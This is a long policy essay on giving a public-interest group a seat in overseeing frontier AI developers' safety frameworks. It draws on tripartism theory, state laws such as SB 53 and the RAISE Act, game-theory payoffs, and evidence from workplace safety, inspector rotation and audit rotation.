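California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework on their websites (Governor of California, 2025). They must also publish transparency reports and assess catastrophic risks, and they face civil penalties for violations, according to *California SB 53* (2025), a summary in the AGORA database. Incident reports and risk assessments go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties. A public-interest group can read what a developer publishes, like anyone else, but has no formal part in enforcement.

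SB 53 provides for a consortium that would plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, but would not oversee developers. According to the California Legislature, the consortium can start only if the state sets aside money for it, and it dissolves after delivering a report due by 1 January 2027.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write rules under the Act. That office and the Attorney General will enforce it, according to *New York joins California*, by the law firm Davis Polk. Members of the public will be able to report critical safety incidents to the office, but that is little more than a right to complain. The office's power to write rules is more promising, because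 the office could perhaps use it to consult a public-interest group regularly or share some evidence with the group. A right to sue would almost certainly need new legislation.

ARI's plan would go further than either state. The federal government would set minimum standards for safety frameworks, and its own examiners would check every covered developer. If a market of competent private verifiers emerged, they would take over part of the compliance work in stages. In the last stage, the developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another. Only the government would impose penalties. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer.

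ARI's table of responsibilities covers the government, the developers and the verifiers, but no public-interest group. ARI argues that the government's permanent power to examine developers would protect the public interest. But that relies on the government resisting capture, which is the problem a third seat is meant to address. According to ARI, the Trump administration currently prevents releases of frontier models regularly, on criteria it has not specified. Outsiders can hardly contest such decisions.

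Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would give private organisations a larger role. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that opted in, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. A race to the bottom is an obvious danger when developers can choose whether to take part, and Ball includes safeguards against it. The proposal also departs from tripartism by preventing some of the people a model harms from suing the developer, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite wanted more outsiders to be able to take a firm to court.

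None of these laws and proposals comes close to giving a public-interest group all three rights:

| Opening | Access to the regulator's evidence | Place in negotiations | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU advisory forum | None | None; gives opinions on request | None |
| EU scientific panel | Some, if the AI Office agrees | Advises the regulator only | None; can send alerts |
| EU complaints by business customers | None | None | None; can complain |
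| EU representative actions | None | None | Some, for approved consumer organisations |
| SB 53 | None beyond published documents | None | None |
| RAISE Act | None beyond published documents | None | None; anyone can report an incident |
| ARI's private verifiers | Yes, for what they examine | None | None |
| Ball's private bodies | Their own, from developers that opt in | Deal directly with developers | Certification only |

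The last two rows describe technical auditors, whose role differs from that of a public-interest group. An auditor checks whether a developer did what it promised, and its findings are useful only if people believe it is neutral. A public-interest group takes a side, using those findings to argue for stronger action when the regulator does too little. If auditors could also sue, developers would treat every audit as preparation for a lawsuit and would probably share less. A group that sold audits to developers would risk its own income whenever it sued one. It is better for the group to read the auditors' reports or hire its own experts. The EU's scientific panel is closer to an auditor than to a public-interest group because its members have to be impartial.

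### Four candidates for one seat

An invented example will make the methods of choosing a group easier to compare. Suppose a legislature creates a seat to oversee one frontier developer's safety framework. The interest it wants to protect is the public's safety from catastrophic risk. The group will join decisions about whether the developer is keeping to its framework, and it will have all three rights. Four organisations want the seat:

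| | A: safety research nonprofit | B: consumer federation | C: civil-liberties group | D: new association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $12 million | $30 million | $8 million | $1 million |
| Share spent on frontier AI | 90% | 5% | 25% | 100% |
| Amount spent on frontier AI | $10.8 million | $1.5 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| Voting members | None | 400,000 | 40,000 | 3,000 |
| Income that raises questions | 60% from a donor who owns shares in the developer | 2% from frontier developers | Nothing from developers | 70% from a rival developer |

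The percentages can mislead because the organisations' budgets differ in size. D works only on frontier AI but spends less on it than B, which spends a twentieth of its budget on the subject. If each organisation's income equals its budget, B receives $600,000 a year from developers, D receives $700,000 from the rival, and A receives $7.2 million from its donor.

Group A knows the most about the interest the statute protects. But its main donor would lose money if the developer had to delay a profitable model, so A might not press for punishment even when the developer was cheating. A also has no members who could vote its leaders out, and Ayres and Braithwaite would refuse it the seat unless it adopted a democratic constitution. Group D's backer gains whenever the developer is in trouble, so D might press for punishment even when the developer was complying.

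B and C have weaker ties to the industry but less knowledge of the risk. B's members care about AI mainly as customers, and may never have asked their federation to think about biological weapons. C might object to some of the developer's safety measures, such as scanning conversations for signs of misuse. If the statute were meant to protect users' privacy rather than prevent catastrophes, that objection would make C the strongest candidate.

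## Choosing the most committed group

None of the four candidates is an obvious choice for a seat concerned with catastrophic risk. The legislature could choose the one most committed to preventing such harm, judging by the money, staff and years each has given to it.

### The case for commitment

Public attention to a danger often fades long before the danger does. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on the political scientist Murray Edelman, who argued that scattered publics tend to get symbolic rewards while concentrated interests hold out for tangible ones. Consumers, for example, celebrate when a legislature passes a law, and ten years later they learn that nobody has enforced it. A frontier developer can afford to keep lawyers working on its safety framework for as long as the framework exists. A committed group would still be reading the test results after journalists and politicians had lost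 interest.

Such commitment is more common than some economic theory predicts. The American economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that people would not find it worthwhile to spend money promoting an interest they share with a large public. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that people still protect spotted owls and campaign against drunk driving. Activists come to see a harm as a moral wrong, and then spend far more time fighting it than their personal stake would justify.

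Conviction of this kind also makes some activists impossible to bribe. When many groups watch a firm, some may include such people by chance. When there is only one seat, whoever chooses the group has to look for them. But people who can't be bribed may also refuse every trade-off. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a union that insists on spending millions to dig out trapped miners, even if that leaves no money for improvements likely to save more lives. A group that thought no benefit could justify any risk from a frontier model would be just as hard to bribe, but it would object to every release.

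Ayres and Braithwaite do not include commitment among their criteria for the seat. A group needs both the means and a motive to contest the public interest, but the motive need not be devotion. The car-rental firms would pass this test, and a passionate association with no engineers would probably fail it. Choosing a group by its commitment is therefore an addition to their theory and a narrower rule than theirs.

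### Measuring commitment

A selector can look at several things, each of which can mislead:

| Measure | Reason to use it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of budget | A group that does little else can't easily drop the subject | Favours tiny groups |
| Absolute spending | It limits how much work the group can do | Favours rich groups, even if they could leave tomorrow |
| Years of work | Long service suggests that the group will stay | Shuts out newcomers |
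| Cases brought | They show a willingness to fight | Favours groups that sue too readily |
| Technical staff | The group needs them to read test results | Many may have worked for a developer, or hope to |

The new association (D) ranks first by share of budget, just ahead of the safety research nonprofit (A). A ranks first by absolute spending, with $10.8 million, far ahead of the civil-liberties group (C), the consumer federation (B) and D, in that order. Neither measure accounts for who funds the groups, which is a serious worry with both A and D.

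It makes more sense to set a minimum level of commitment than to give the seat to whichever group has the most. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year and the groups spend their frontier AI money on nothing else, A can employ 43, C 8, B 6 and D 4. Suppose the seat needs two lawyers and three people who can interpret safety tests. Then A, B and C could all do the job, but D could not. A's other 38 specialists might improve its work, but they would matter less than the first five.

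B's low budget share is a risk because B could move its $1.5 million to another cause without most of its members noticing. But a broad federation can monitor a subject with few resources. In the early 1980s, the Australian consumer federation that Braithwaite headed sat on only about fifty technical standards committees at a time. It declined seats on many others "for the time being" but asked for draft standards and minutes so that it could step in later if needed.

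Years of work are also useful evidence because a regulator and a developer can deal more openly with someone who expects to meet them again. A lawyer for a public-interest group told the legal scholar Errol Meidinger that he cared about his reputation for keeping his word because he had worked on air pollution for a long time and planned to continue.

### Temptation and zeal

The main objection to choosing the most committed group is that it may also be the most aggressive. Ayres and Braithwaite distinguish a *tempted* group, which punishes a complying firm because it gains from doing so, from a *zealous* group, which does so even when it would gain more by holding back.

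The payoffs from the enforcement game show the difference between a tempted group and a zealous one. A group gets 8 if it leaves a complying firm alone and 10 if it punishes the firm. But if the firm then stops cooperating and the fight continues, the group gets only 6 in each later round. In that case, the group gains 2 now by punishing the firm and loses 2 in every later round. It therefore does better to hold back if it values each round more than half as much as the one before, allowing for the chance that there won't be another. A tempted group values the future less than that, perhaps because it doubts that anyone will invite it back, while a zealous group values the future more than that and punishes the firm anyway.

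A commitment to stay for many years makes a group less likely to give in to temptation, while strong feeling about the cause may make it zealous. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest several reasons for zeal. Activists may need to see themselves as heroes. Union leaders can win more votes with a glorious defeat than with a quiet settlement, and an environmental group that thrives on conflict may lose donors or members if it becomes conciliatory. Australian Labor politicians complained that such groups preferred a "warm inner glow" to results.

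This makes budget share an awkward measure. A group that works only on frontier AI probably raises most of its money by warning about the danger, and could lose some of it by announcing that a developer had behaved well. B could make the same announcement and lose little, because most of its supporters joined for other reasons.

### Whether exclusion causes zeal

Ayres and Braithwaite reply that groups are often zealous because governments shut them out. A group with no regular part in decisions gets only occasional chances to force a punishment, and it has good reason to take each one because officials and firms may undo any compromise once the group is no longer involved. Its leaders also have little to show their members except symbolic victories. If the group had real power and its members could see the results, they would have more reason to vote out a leader who wasted opportunities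 on gestures.

They offer the Australian Council of Trade Unions and the Swedish Trade Union Confederation as examples of powerful groups that prefer cooperation. The Australian example is based on what one author saw over four years as the union leaders dealt with business and government on an advisory council. The evidence is thin because governments may have given these federations influence after seeing that they were moderate.

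Their more formal argument concerns information. Suppose a group can't tell whether a firm is complying, but thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it is. If the group punishes the firm, it can expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. If it leaves the firm alone, it can expect 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2. The group does better by punishing at any other probability too, because punishing gives it 2 more if the firm is complying and 6 more if the firm is cheating.

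By the same sum, information alone does not solve the problem. In a single encounter, a group certain that the firm was complying would still get 10 by punishing it and 8 by leaving it alone. Information helps when the parties will meet again, because the group can then reward compliance and punish cheating. It also helps a group that gives some weight to the firm's interests. With a degree of capture of 0.4, for example, the group values punishment at 6 whether or not the firm is complying, and values leaving the firm alone at 8 if it is complying and 4 if it is cheating. Such a group leaves the firm alone whenever it thinks compliance more likely than not, so better evidence will make its choice right more often.

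An uninformed group also changes how the firm behaves. If the group always judged correctly, the firm would get 8 by complying and 6 by cheating. When the group is wrong, it attacks a firm that complies, which gets 0, or tolerates one that cheats, which gets 10. If the group is wrong a quarter of the time, complying is worth 0.75 × 8 = 6 to the firm on average, and cheating is worth 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 = 7. With these payoffs, cheating becomes the better choice once the group is wrong more than one time in six. This is a strong reason to give the group the regulator's evidence, however moderate its leaders are.

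Ayres and Braithwaite add that a zealous group with the right to sue would still have to persuade a judge, with the regulator and the firm both giving evidence against it. That should stop the weakest cases, though a developer might still face months of legal costs and delay.

### Evidence from workplace safety

*Cooperative Regulatory Enforcement and the Politics of Administrative Effectiveness* (Scholz 1991) provides the main evidence that zeal does harm. It studied how well the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety agency, prevented injuries in 34 states. Enforcement worked better where it was cooperative, meaning strict mainly with the worst firms. But the people this approach was meant to benefit opposed and sabotaged it, and enforcement was less effective where labour was more involved.

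Ayres and Braithwaite warn that the causation may run the other way. Scholz measured labour involvement by complaints per worker, and workers may complain more because enforcement is failing. A right to complain also gives workers far less power than a place in negotiations. Scholz himself argued that groups with so little influence have reason to insist on strict punishment whenever they can.

Later work makes the harmful reading less likely. *Can Government Facilitate Cooperation* (Scholz and Gray, 1997) tracked injuries at 6,842 plants from 1979 to 1985 and separated inspections requested by workers from routine ones. Routine inspections reduced injuries only when OSHA imposed a penalty, but requested inspections reduced them with or without one. Scholz and Gray concluded that requested inspections worked mainly by providing information, since a complaint signals that workers don't trust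 the plant's safety.

The distinction matters because a broader analysis of the same plants, *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?*, grouped all inspections together and missed the effect of the workers' complaints. It found no effect from inspections without penalties, although injuries fell by 22 percent over the next few years at plants that OSHA inspected and penalised.

These results and the comparison of states could both be right. A complaint could make one plant safer but draw inspectors away from a more dangerous one, so that the state as a whole did worse. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that worker involvement is mostly a nuisance.

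The Australian state of Victoria is a better test of what people do with real power. Its 1985 safety law let elected representatives inspect the workplace, see the employer's information about hazards, issue notices requiring improvements, and order work to stop if someone was in immediate danger. The La Trobe/Melbourne Occupational Health and Safety Project studied the law's first years and reported the results in *Victorian Occupational Health and Safety*. It received questionnaires from 239 of the 317 representatives it approached, and examined 64 disputes over notices and 30 work stoppages.

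The Criminology Research Council's *Victorian occupational health and safety legislation*, a summary of the project, says that the chaos some people had predicted in industrial relations did not happen, and that by all accounts the system was working relatively well. The project did not formally evaluate the law's effectiveness, and the researchers heard much more from representatives than from employers, fewer than one in five of whom replied. Even so, the lack of chaos is evidence against the fear that people will abuse such powers as soon as they get them.

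The calm could also mean that representatives were afraid to use their powers, or didn't care enough to. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a 1990 article by Kit Carson, who directed the project, and Cathy Henenberg, who worked on it full-time. They cite it for the reluctance of most representatives to act against their own employer, and for the view that weakness, disorganisation or apathy is a bigger problem than zeal.

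The joint safety committees in Rees's *Reforming the Workplace* showed a similar weakness. They worked at seven large construction sites in California. The setting was favourable because the programme grew out of a federal policy of self-regulation for industries with good safety records. The workers who deferred to managers lacked power more than commitment, even though they could have called in a government umpire. Workers on the committees weren't timid with everyone. One member told Rees that he could shout at a colleague over a hazard without causing lasting ill feeling.

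These studies are only indirect evidence about the four candidates. Workplace representatives depend on the firm for their wages, while an outside nonprofit can criticise a developer without risking its members' jobs. None of the studies tested an independent activist group with all three rights of tripartism. Even so, groups need paid lawyers, which is another reason to give a group's staff more weight than its enthusiasm.

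### How much a group can overask

Some zeal may do no harm if the firm is pushing the other way. Suppose the law requires a developer to give outside experts 100 hours to test each model before release, and the developer asks for 80. If the regulator asks for 100 and the two split the difference, the experts get 90 hours. The result changes when a group joins the bargaining:

| Hours the group asks for | Midpoint between developer and group | Average of developer, regulator and group |
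|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 93.3 |
| 120 | 100 | 100 |
| 140 | 110 | 106.7 |
| 150 | 115 | 110 |

Under the midpoint rule, a demand of 120 hours produces a result that meets the legal standard exactly, and a demand of 140 produces one that misses it by as much as the original 90 did. If the regulator's position also counts, the break-even demand rises from 140 to 150.

Both rules assume that the group has as much influence as the developer, which Ayres and Braithwaite think improbable. If the group's position counts for only half as much as each of the others, a demand of 140 hours produces exactly 100, and the group could ask for up to 190 before it did more harm than good. Ayres and Braithwaite add that courts make it easier to challenge a regulator for demanding more than the law requires than for demanding less, so a firm has a remedy if the group pushes too far.

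A high demand may even be useful when the law has fallen behind the technology. If newer models need more testing and the regulator now wants 110 hours, a group that asks for 140 brings the average to 110. Without the group, the regulator and the developer would settle on 95.

A zealous group is much less useful when the developer is honest. If the developer offers the full 100 hours and the regulator agrees, there is no shortfall for the group to correct. If the group still demanded 140, the result would rise to 120 under the midpoint rule, or to about 113 under the average. The developer would pay for testing that the law doesn't require, and would learn that it does better by opening with a low offer. Before giving a committed group the seat, a selector should therefore check whether it has ever dropped a complaint after seeing a company's evidence, or said publicly that a company had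 kept its promises.

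## Rotating the seat among groups

If the legislature picks one group, the other candidates are excluded, and the developer can spend years trying to influence that group. The legislature could instead let several groups hold the seat in turn. The developer would then have less time to sound out each group's leaders and, in the long run, more groups to win over. Rotation would also represent interests that would lose if only one group were chosen. In the invented example, the consumer federation (B) and the civil-liberties group (C) could both serve, even if the legislature thought the safety research nonprofit (A) knew more about the risks.

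The need to win over more groups is a weaker protection against capture than it seems. When two groups hold seats together, either can go to court, so the developer has to capture both, whereas under rotation it only has to capture the one in the seat. Rotation increases the total effort if the developer can win over a group once, for example by befriending its leaders, because it has to start again with each newcomer. It adds no effort if the developer has to win each favour separately. A developer that wants leniency for just one dangerous release only has to capture the group in the seat at the time.

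### Who has proposed or tried it

Few theorists, if any, seem to have proposed rotating a public-interest seat. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the same parties to keep meeting, in line with the political scientist Robert Axelrod's advice to "enlarge the shadow of the future". The law professor Saule Omarova, writing in The American Prospect after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, called for a Public Interest Council to watch over American financial regulators. Academics, respected public figures and representatives of consumer groups would sit on it together rather than taking turns. The council could subpoena information but not enforce the law.

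The closest working example is the board of UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV and AIDS. Five of its 38 seats belong to non-governmental organisations (NGOs), one from each of five regions. Under *The NGO Delegation's Terms of Reference* (UNAIDS PCB NGO Delegation, 2023), an NGO serves for two years, or three at most, and must then sit out at least one term before applying again. Each region also has an alternate, usually the newer arrival, who takes over when the main delegate leaves. The work is unpaid, and the NGO must free its delegate for at least ten hours a week. One person normally serves the whole term because of the "steep learning curve".

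The UNAIDS system is closer to compulsory turnover than to a rota, because NGOs apply for the seats and the current delegates choose among them. This helps the delegates find people who can do the work, but a captured delegation could pick successors like itself. The NGOs also have no vote, and the board doesn't investigate or prosecute firms. UNAIDS is therefore good evidence that unpaid advocates can hand over a seat every few years, but it provides little evidence about whether doing so prevents capture.

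### Why a short turn can end cooperation

The enforcement game, with the same payoffs as before (T = 10, R = 8, P = 6 and S = 0), shows what rotation puts at risk. Suppose the group and the firm both play tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other side's last move. Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. It is the player's discount factor (the value of a guaranteed payoff next round as a fraction of the same payoff now) multiplied by the chance that there will be another round.

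A group tempted to punish a complying firm and then keep fighting still does better to cooperate if δ is greater than (T − R)/(T − P), or 0.5, the same threshold as before. The group could instead punish the firm in one round and make peace in the next by accepting the firm's retaliation. Each time, it would gain T − R = 2 and then lose R − S = 8 a round later, so cooperation is better if δ is greater than (T − R)/(R − S), or 0.25. Cooperation is stable only if δ exceeds both thresholds.

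With a discount factor of 0.95, everything depends on how long the group expects to stay:

| Average length of a turn | Chance of another round | δ | Does cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 0.50 | 0.475 | No |
| 3 rounds | 0.67 | 0.63 | Yes |
| 5 rounds | 0.80 | 0.76 | Yes |
| 10 rounds | 0.90 | 0.855 | Yes |

The break-even point is just over two rounds, but it rises with the temptation, T. If T were 12, δ would have to exceed 0.67, and the group would need an average turn of about 3.4 rounds. A short-lived group can also end the cooperation between a regulator and a firm that expect to deal with each other for decades, because the group can go to court alone.

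These figures assume that nobody knows which round will be the last, and Ayres and Braithwaite likewise describe a game of "uncertain duration". A fixed term is worse, because if everyone knows that the group will leave after five rounds, it has nothing to lose by punishing the firm in the fifth. The firm expects this and cheats in that round, to get 6 instead of 0. Since cooperation will fail in the fifth round anyway, neither side has a reason to cooperate in the fourth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real organisations may not think so far ahead, but cooperation would still be at risk in the last round or two of every group's turn.

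If the developer would retaliate against the next group, a departing group that cares about public safety has as much reason to hold back as one that is staying. The group's payoff represents public safety, which still matters after the group has gone. Only its interest in its own record, such as a court victory to show its donors, ends with its turn. But if the developer gives each new group a fresh start, a departing group's attack does the public no harm, so concern for safety no longer gives it a reason to hold back.

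Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy of social disapproval would help too. If disapproval lowered the payoff from punishing a complying firm from 10 to 9, δ would only have to exceed 0.33, and even a turn of two rounds would be long enough. But people who will soon leave may not care much what the other participants think of them. Each newcomer also arrives without a record, and tit for tat requires both sides to cooperate before they have any evidence about each other.

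### What happens when inspectors and auditors rotate

The best evidence that new inspectors report more problems comes from restaurant inspections. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, analysed 426,831 inspections of about 61,000 Florida restaurants between 2004 and 2010. Inspectors visiting a restaurant for the first time reported 27 percent more violations than inspectors who had been there before. After adjusting for differences in inspectors' strictness and tastes, Jin and Lee found that a newcomer still reported 13 to 18 percent more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit.

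They attribute this to a returning inspector's tendency to check the places where she found trouble last time, which the restaurant cleans first. They do not think capture was the reason, since only 1.6 percent of regular inspections led to a fine, a separate office set the amount, and a restaurant that wanted to bribe an inspector would have had reason to do so on the first visit.

In a simulation that assigned inspectors at random, first visits rose from 27 percent of inspections to more than 80 percent, and reported violations rose by 11 to 18 percent. Making every inspector as strict as the strictest one would have increased reported violations by at least twelve times as much. Reported violations therefore depended far more on how strict the inspectors were than on how often they changed.

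The extra attention also fades quickly, which limits the benefit of rotation. Most of it had gone by the second visit, and each later visit lowered the count by less than 2 percent. Suppose a new group found 15 percent more problems in its first round and no more than usual after that. Rotating the seat every five rounds would then uncover only about 3 percent more problems than never rotating it. Getting most of the benefit would require rotating the seat almost every round, which is too often for cooperation to last.

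Financial auditing has tested the rotation of whole organisations. In 2016 the European Union began requiring banks, insurers and large listed companies to change their audit firm periodically. The basic limit was ten years, though Poland allowed only five, according to Board Agenda (2017). Pettinicchio and co-authors (2021) studied a system in which both the audit firm and the partner in charge of the audit had to rotate. Changing the partner appeared to improve audit quality and investors' trust in reported earnings. Changing the firm as well had no measurable extra benefit, although they could not rule out that the new partners did better because the firms also rotated.

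Federsel (2024), in *Fresh‐look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, viewed changing the firm more favourably. The study examined which parts of a company's accounts auditors singled out as needing most attention. Changing the firm seemed to free the audit from the previous firm's standard approach, while new partners may have had less influence because firms replace their people gradually. However, among Dutch listed companies, errors were more likely in the first year after a change of audit firm.

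These results apply only partly to a public-interest group. An auditor that is strict could lose its fee from the company it checks, so a long relationship threatens its independence in a way that wouldn't apply to a group with no income from the developer. A new group would find it at least as hard as a new auditor to learn about the company, because it has far fewer staff than a large audit firm. And auditors don't negotiate over enforcement or take their clients to court, so the studies don't show whether cooperation would survive a change of group.

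Short service may also leave people less able to stand up to politicians. Feinstein and Zaring (2024) studied 684 current and former members of eleven American regulatory commissions and found that members other than the chair increasingly leave before their terms end. They argue that shorter tenures help explain why independent commissions fall short of expectations. The causation could partly run the other way, since chairs have taken power from their colleagues, who then have less reason to stay.

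### Designing a rota

A legislature that still wants rotation should set terms by the number of model releases instead of years. If the developer releases a major model every four months, a two-year term covers six releases. If it releases one a year, the same term covers only two, which is too few for cooperation in the example. When releases come very quickly, the term also needs a minimum length in months, or the group will leave before it understands the developer's tests.

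Measuring terms in releases instead of years also makes it harder for the developer to wait out a strict group. Under a two-year term, a developer could hold back a risky model for the last few weeks of the term and submit it to the next group. If the term ends only after a set number of releases, the developer gains nothing by delaying. It might try to use up the term with minor models, so the regulator would have to decide which releases count. It could still stall an investigation until the group left, unless each group kept the right to finish the cases it had opened.

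Ending each group's turn at random would deal with the problem of a known last round. Suppose each group is guaranteed three releases, and after the third and each later one, a draw gives it a two-in-three chance of staying for another. The average turn is still five releases and δ never falls below 0.63, but nobody can plan the handover.

Having the next group serve first as deputy would make that easier. It could sit in on negotiations and read the evidence for several releases before taking over, as the alternates at UNAIDS do. If the deputy could also sue, the developer would have to capture two groups at once, which made buying tolerance unprofitable in the earlier example. Where there are several seats, staggered terms also keep some experienced members in place. The UNAIDS PCB NGO Delegation explains that UNAIDS started its government members on terms of different lengths for this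 reason.

A fixed order is simple and gives every group time to prepare, but it also lets the developer know years ahead which group will hold the seat for each release. A lottery among eligible groups prevents this and keeps the developer from choosing the group. J-PAL's *Improving Industrial Pollution Regulations in India* offers some evidence that this matters. It describes an experiment in which plants reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations after a reform that assigned environmental auditors to them at random instead of letting them choose their own. But the reform also changed how auditors were paid and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings, so the whole reduction can't be credited to random assignment.

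Neither method protects the public if a weak group holds the seat during a critical release. If two of the four candidates were unfit for the job, and the four drew lots to review each of three dangerous models, there would be an 87.5 percent chance that an unfit group reviewed at least one. A legislature that picks one group can try to pick the best, but a rota eventually gives the seat to the worst group on the list. The list therefore has to exclude groups that could not do the job alone.

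There may not be enough groups for a rota. The new association (D) has too few specialists, and A's main donor owns shares in the developer. If the legislature rejected both, only B and C would remain. A bar on immediate return, like the one at UNAIDS, stops a group from becoming entrenched, but if the seat also has a deputy, the rota needs at least three groups: one in the seat, one preparing and one sitting out. B and C could only swap the roles of member and deputy. It would be simpler to give both permanent seats, so that the developer always faced two groups with a reason to cooperate. Each group could still replace its lead negotiator every few releases, as audit firms do with their lead partners, so that someone new examines the evidence.

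## Choosing by competition, popular support or published tests

Two permanent seats would give both groups time to build a working relationship with the developer, but a group that can't lose its seat may become lazy or too friendly. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer is contestability, which means that another group could always take over the seat.

### How the threat of replacement works

The idea comes from the theory of contestable markets, which William Baumol and two other economists developed. A firm with few or no competitors may still keep its prices low if a newcomer could easily take its customers. Suppose only one airline flies between two towns, at a cost of $100 per passenger. If it charges $150, another airline can move a plane onto the route, charge $140 and fill its seats. If the first airline then cuts its fare, the newcomer can move its plane to another route and has lost little.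 The first airline therefore keeps its fare close to $100 even though it has no competitors. The argument fails if entering the market is expensive and the newcomer can't recover its money when it leaves.

Ayres and Braithwaite apply this theory to the contest between groups for the seat and to the contest within a group for the job of negotiator. For either contest to work, ordinary members of many groups must be able to find out what deals the negotiators have made. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that such competition may sound unrealistic, but they think this is because public-interest groups usually have no power worth competing for.

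A contest inside a group is easier to arrange than one between groups. A rival group has to hire experts and learn about the developer's tests before it can make a serious bid. A team of five specialists at $250,000 each costs $1.25 million a year. If the rival prepares for a year and has a one-in-four chance of winning, that works out to $5 million per seat won. A challenger inside the group needs only votes and, if elected, takes over its existing staff and files.

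A group can also put pressure on decision-makers by being ready to join them. The Australian consumer federation, for example, turned down places on standards committees but kept receiving their drafts and minutes. It trusted the national standards association to warn it when a committee took up product safety or anything else that mattered to consumers. The association had good reason to do so, because the federation would probably have found out anyway and caused political trouble. With only some reading to do, the federation could threaten to join far more committees than it had the resources to sit on.

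The example shows that a small organisation can keep its options open with few resources. It is weaker evidence that the committees behaved better as a result, because Ayres and Braithwaite do not compare the standards that committees wrote with and without a consumer member.

### Whether a possible rival is enough

Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge a conflicting view, which they quote from Ross Cheit's 1990 book on American safety standards. On that view, what matters is "who actually participates, not who theoretically could". A group that could take part but doesn't makes no arguments, and the participants may forget that others could join.

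The makeup of the European committee that writes technical standards for the AI Act lends this objection some support. In January 2025, Euronews (2025) reported on a study of the committee's 143 members by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Companies and consultancies supplied 78 members, or 55 percent, while civil society supplied about 13, or 9 percent. Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google alone had at least 13. A headcount can't show whether the companies got the standards they wanted, but industry took most of the places despite the possibility that more consumer or civil-rights groups might join.

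Airlines once looked like the best example of a contestable market but turned out to be a poor one. If the theory of contestable markets were right, the threat of entry would hold fares down even on routes with a single airline, so the number of competing airlines would make little difference. Several studies tested these predictions against data on American airlines and rejected them. The notes to *Tripartism* show that Ayres did one of these studies.

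He and Braithwaite reply that a failure in economic markets doesn't show whether political influence can be contestable. That is true, but the comparison with airlines isn't encouraging. An airline can move a plane to a new route quickly, while a public-interest group may need a year to understand how a developer tests its models. If the threat of entry was too weak to discipline airlines, it will probably be even weaker here, unless someone makes entry easier.

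The state could do that by paying the runner-up to stay prepared. A grant of $500,000 a year would keep two specialists working on the subject, so the runner-up would need only three more to take over. It would also need material to read, as the Australian federation had, but much of the evidence about a frontier model is confidential.

Ayres and Braithwaite expect contests to be rare. They imagine "extended periods of peaceful apathy", with an occasional alarm that brings members back into action and, even more rarely, a purge. They also think the shame of selling out matters more than the fear of losing office. When people see a corrupt guardian disgraced, most other guardians stop thinking of a bribe as something they might take. Shame could be a deterrent even if groups seldom replaced one another, but only if members found out about the betrayal.

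### Who should do the choosing

Someone still has to decide which group wins, and a developer that can influence that decision may not need to influence the group.

A regulator knows the field and can choose quickly, but one captured by the developer can pick a group that will never object. The developer would then gain as much from cheating as if there were no group, and the public might believe that someone was watching the developer. Even an honest government can get used to dealing with one group. British agriculture ministries, for example, long treated the National Farmers' Union as almost the sole representative of farmers.

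A peak council knows the groups better and doesn't have to work with the developer every day. The Australian federation played this role when it chose consumer representatives for government committees. But a developer that won over the council's leaders could influence every seat the council fills. The council may also favour its largest members and ignore groups that never joined.

Open reporting gave the Australian federation some protection. Former representatives were among the few who read the committee meeting reports, and their complaints sometimes led to a successor's removal.

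The political theorists Joshua Cohen and Joel Rogers wanted voters to choose the groups. They were concerned about the legitimacy of giving one group a public role and excluding the rest, so they proposed that every citizen's view should have equal weight in the choice. Political parties would say in their election platforms which groups or peak councils they would favour, and on what conditions. Voters would also choose the criteria for selecting groups and the rules for holding them accountable.

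Naming the group in party platforms puts the choice in the open, but few people would vote on the oversight of AI developers when taxes and hospitals are also at stake. A party could therefore promise the seat to a loyal group, or to one that a donor liked, and lose few votes. The winning party would also have a reason to replace the group whenever power changed hands, however well it had worked. Platforms seem better suited to setting the rules for the seat than to naming the group.

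The political scientist Philippe Schmitter proposed giving every citizen a voucher to assign to a group of their choice, which would exchange it for public money. The state could give the seat to the group that collected the most vouchers. A developer would then have no single official to bribe, but it could still advertise to influence how citizens assign their vouchers.

Suppose citizens assign 200,000 vouchers, worth $10 each, to the four candidates from the earlier example. The consumer federation (B) receives 90,000, the civil-liberties group (C) 60,000, the safety research nonprofit (A) 40,000 and the new association (D) 10,000. D needs 80,001 more to win. If each extra voucher takes $5 of advertising, the rival developer that funds D can win it the seat for about $400,000. D would then collect about $900,000 from the public, more than twice what the campaign cost. A voucher scheme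 would therefore need limits on campaign spending, and perhaps an average over several years so that one advertising campaign could not decide the result.

None of these choosers is safe alone, but a legislature with two seats to fill could assign each to a different chooser. If the regulator picked one group and a peak council picked the other, a developer that had captured the regulator would still face a group the regulator did not choose. This protects the public only if the second group can go to court without the first one's agreement.

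### The closed shop

Every method that picks a winner excludes other groups. Critics made this "closed shop" complaint about the negotiated standards that William Ruckelshaus introduced when he ran the US Environmental Protection Agency. In ordinary American rulemaking, the agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may comment, and the agency has to explain its decision. A negotiation gives its participants much more influence, and other groups may not see the result until it is hard to change.

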